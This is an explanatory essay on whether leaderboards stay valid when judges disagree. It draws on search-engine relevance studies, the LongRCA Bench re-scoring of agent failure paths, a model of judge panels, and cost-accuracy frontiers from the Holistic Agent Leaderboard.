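A leaderboard is still usable when judges disagree, as long as their labels all put the agents in the same order. Researchers can check this by re-scoring the same agent outputs with another person's labels and comparing the rankings. Most of the evidence comes from search engines, because people have argued since the 1950s about which documents answer a query.

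### Swapping the assessors of search engines

An early comparison of two indexing systems collapsed because the two teams running it disagreed about which documents were relevant. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, recounts that the teams searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests and judged the results separately. Even after they considered each other's choices, their rate of agreement was only 30.9%. Later tests used a single judge for each request, which avoids the disagreement but doesn't show whether another judge's ratings would have changed which system scored higher.

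*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether disagreement about relevance changes how search systems rank. Voorhees ran the study at NIST, the US standards institute, using systems from a shared evaluation, TREC-4. The person who wrote each of the 48 search topics had judged which documents were relevant to it. Two other assessors then judged a sample of the same documents, up to 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant per topic. Voorhees ranked the systems under different combinations of these labels, for example using the topic writer's labels for one topic and another assessor's for the next.

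The assessors often disagreed. Overlap measures their agreement as the number of documents both call relevant, divided by the number at least one calls relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), which reanalyses the data, gives Voorhees's figures for overlap with the topic's author as 0.421 for one new assessor and 0.494 for the other. Its estimates for the full set of documents are lower, at 0.295 and 0.350, because the sample contained an unusually large share of relevant documents.

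Overlap makes agreement look worse than the measures used for agents do, because it ignores documents that both assessors reject. If we count those too, the reanalysis implies that the author and the first new assessor agreed on about 91% of documents, with a kappa of about 0.44. That is close to the kappa of 0.45 for yes-or-no verdicts on process in CUAVerifierBench.

Yet the ranking of the systems hardly changed. Kendall's tau between rankings averaged 0.938. The 33 systems that searched the full TREC-4 collection form 528 pairs, and at that tau roughly 16 pairs are ordered differently in two rankings. NIST reports similar results with other queries, measures and types of assessor.

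This stability arises partly because every system is scored against the same labels, so a strict assessor lowers all the scores together. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warns that absolute scores still change with the assessor. Averaging also helps, because an odd set of judgements on one topic carries only 1/48 of the weight.

This stability has limits. The 2012 reanalysis cites simulations in which overly strict assessors left the rankings intact but overly lenient ones disrupted them. It also cites a legal search evaluation, with much of the searching done by people, in which correcting the assessors' errors changed the relative scores considerably. Saracevic reports a more basic objection from the researcher Stephen Harter, who dismissed most of the early re-scoring studies because they hadn't involved real users. The absence of users matters because assessors who do the same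 job may share assumptions that users don't.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment with modern systems. Eight retrieval researchers relabelled documents for 43 queries on a four-grade scale, two per query. Overlap fell to 0.15, but tau was 0.897. (For Voorhees's study they list an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.89, a little below the TREC-4 figures.) Systems built on large language models changed rank the most. Some that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results dropped significantly, so a high average correlation can hide large changes for individual systems.

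Some of the disagreement arose because the annotators imagined different users. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator pictured someone who wanted to know how a sibling's condition would develop. The other pictured a medical reader who already knew the definitions and needed only the connection between the two conditions. These imagined users are hidden context, like the loss an expert has in mind when comparing two flight lookups.

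### The closest test on agents

In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) re-scored agents' paths. Their benchmark contains 1,140 failed paths, and the task is to find the step that introduced the decisive error. In one path, an agent planning a trip recorded a nightly room price of $317 as the total for two nights. Later checks missed the mistake, and the trip went over its $1,200 budget.

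Twenty-two computer science students labelled the paths. At least two students independently labelled 294 of the paths, which gave 310 pairs of labels. The two students chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. They agreed more often about which role in the workflow was responsible (66.1% of the time).

The team then re-scored six automatic methods for finding the error. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program picked one student's label at random for each path and scored the methods against those labels.

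| Scoring rule | Same method first | Order of all six unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 100% | 98.39% |
| Within five steps | 99.68% | 72.15% |

The team's own method, RCTA, ranked first. It led by 4.8 points on exact steps under the final labels, and its lead stayed between 3.1 and 8.8 points in 95% of the redraws. So people who agree on fewer than half of the individual labels can still identify the same winner, at least when it has a clear lead. The lower ranks were less stable under the looser rule.

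The students in this experiment were locating failures, not choosing between successful paths. They were all looking for one step that fit a written definition, but two experts comparing a short path with one that includes cross-checks may want different things.

The redraws also mix the students' labels. Suppose one student always blames the first suspicious step and another always blames the last. Because the program chooses separately for each path, nearly every redraw contains some labels from both, and their habits partly cancel out. Voorhees's combinations of assessors have the same effect. To test how the ranking changes when a whole panel has different preferences, researchers need to replace all of a person's labels at once or bring in a different group of people.

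### When the panel decides the winner

Suppose two agents, Quick and Thorough, complete every request. Quick always takes the short path, and Thorough always cross-checks. Each judge consistently prefers one or the other, so Thorough's win rate equals the share of judges who value thoroughness. If that share is 40% on one panel and 60% on another, Thorough loses 40 to 60 on the first and wins 60 to 40 on the second, although neither agent has changed. Adding more requests, or more judges from the same population, wouldn't show which agent should rank higher, because someone still has to decide whether that population is the right one.

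Now suppose instead that one agent succeeds on 80% of requests and another on 70%, and that judges mislabel 10% of attempts at random. The expected scores are

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

The errors shrink the gap from ten points to eight but don't reverse it. With 100 independent requests per agent, the worse agent would come out ahead about one time in ten. With 1,000, that would happen less than once in 10,000 tests.

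Most comparisons fall between these two cases. As in ToolEval, let a successful path automatically beat a failed one, and let the judges' taste decide the remaining pairs. If *a* is the share of pairs in which only Thorough succeeds, *b* the share in which only Quick does, and *p* the share of judges who value thoroughness, then

Thorough's win rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*

| Only Thorough succeeds | Only Quick succeeds | Win rate if *p* = 40% | Win rate if *p* = 60% |
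|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 15% | 5% | 47% | 63% |
| 30% | 5% | 56% | 69% |

Changing the panel reverses the order in the first two rows. In the third row, Thorough's lead in success is large enough that it ranks higher under either panel.

Taste matters more as agents improve, because fewer pairs contain a failure that decides which path is better. Two models in DetourBench already succeeded in more than 90% of their attempts. On RideWay's held-out tasks, the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed only because of the penalties for extra calls and turns.

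A panel can easily be unrepresentative by chance. If a team randomly recruits ten people from an evenly divided population, there is about a 75% chance that at least six will share the same preference. With a single judge, Thorough's win rate would be either 0% or 100%.

The usual error bars can leave this out. Suppose ten judges with fixed tastes each compare the same 100 pairs. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. But the result depends on only ten tastes, so the standard error for the wider population of judges is about 16 points. Resampling whole judges instead of single votes would show this uncertainty.

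### Reporting without hiding the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to publish success and cost as separate numbers. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* does this for nine benchmarks. Two of its agents tied with a 56.0% success rate on τ-bench's airline tasks, but one cost $42.11 to run and the other $11.36.

When the more accurate agent also costs more, the trade-off can be shown with a cost-accuracy frontier, which contains the agents that give the highest accuracy available for the money. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Kapoor and colleagues, proposed this way of comparing agents. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) summarizes the argument that a benchmark that ignores cost lets agents make unlimited calls for tiny gains. The frontier also accounts for mixtures of agents. Sending half of all requests to one agent and half to another gives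 the average of their accuracies at the average of their costs, so an agent that does worse than such a mixture is off the frontier.

Princeton's three best results on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, illustrate the choice:

| Model | Accuracy | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 53.1% | $24.60 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 64.8% | $77.28 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 69.1% | $116.63 |

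Moving from the first to the second costs about $4.50 per percentage point, and moving from the second to the third costs about $9.15. Among these three, a buyer willing to pay $6 for another point would choose o4-mini at high effort, while one willing to pay $10 would choose GPT-5. Both can use the same table despite their different priorities. In the earlier decision-theory example, both paths would be on the frontier because the short one is cheaper and the cross-checking one is more accurate.

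The frontier rules out some agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier, and the most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and another $171, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

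Kapoor and colleagues also found that agents that explicitly verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. If the checks caused this, a cost-accuracy frontier would reflect both the higher accuracy and the cost of the extra calls. But an agent that gets stuck early has nothing to verify, so part of the association may reflect easier tasks.

Which agents are on the frontier depends on how cost is measured. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, the units of text a model processes, but in only one when they counted dollars. Prices also change, and the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Their leaderboard leaves out waiting time because running many tests in parallel would distort it. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots separate frontiers for cost and time,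 so readers can use the one that matters more to them. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* also publishes a cost-performance frontier. Princeton has paused adding new models to its leaderboard to concentrate on measuring reliability.

Accuracy can also hide differences between mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details. Test designers could state who the user is and how large a loss each kind of mistake would cause, then publish the ranking for several users. This would reduce the disagreement that comes from missing facts. In the earlier example, readers would see the ranking reverse at a loss of 50.

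When judges disagree because they value different things, evaluators can report results separately for each group of judges. Suppose Thorough wins 85% of votes from people who say they want answers checked and 10% from people who say they want speed. Readers can weight the two figures to match their own users, and Thorough ranks higher if more than 53% of those users want checking. Evaluators should form the groups from a separate questionnaire or a separate set of pairs. If they sort judges by the same votes they report, the groups will differ even if everyone voted at random.

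An overall win rate doesn't show how the judges' votes split on each pair. An agent could win 60% of the votes because every pair split 60 to 40, or because all the judges preferred it on 60% of the requests and its rival on the rest. In the second case the judges agree completely, and a buyer could send each kind of request to the agent that handles it better. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need several judges for every pair, which costs more than collecting one vote on each of many pairs.

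### The case for one number

Buyers and developers have good reason to object to separate results. A company that needs a booking agent has to choose one, and a developer who trains an agent with reinforcement learning needs a single score for each attempt. Separate results also let vendors advertise whichever one ranks their agent first.

But buyers don't all need the same score. An airline can enter its own price for a tool call and its own estimate of the harm from a wrong booking into the expected-cost formula and get a single ranking. A company that answers casual questions about airport terminals can enter different values and get its own ranking. Neither could recover its ranking from a published average of success and efficiency, because the average already fixes how much each measure counts. A developer can also train on one score, provided the weights are public and reflect the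 needs of the users the agent is meant to serve.

The worry about vendors is harder to answer, since people will quote a headline figure whatever is printed beside it. Organisers can reduce the problem by naming a default user and fixing the weights before they see any results. Next to the headline ranking, they can print the range of error penalties and panel mixes over which the order holds. If Quick stays ahead across the plausible range, one number is enough. If the order reverses when the share of judges who value thoroughness rises from 49% to 51%, a buyer should treat the two agents as tied until they know what their own users want.
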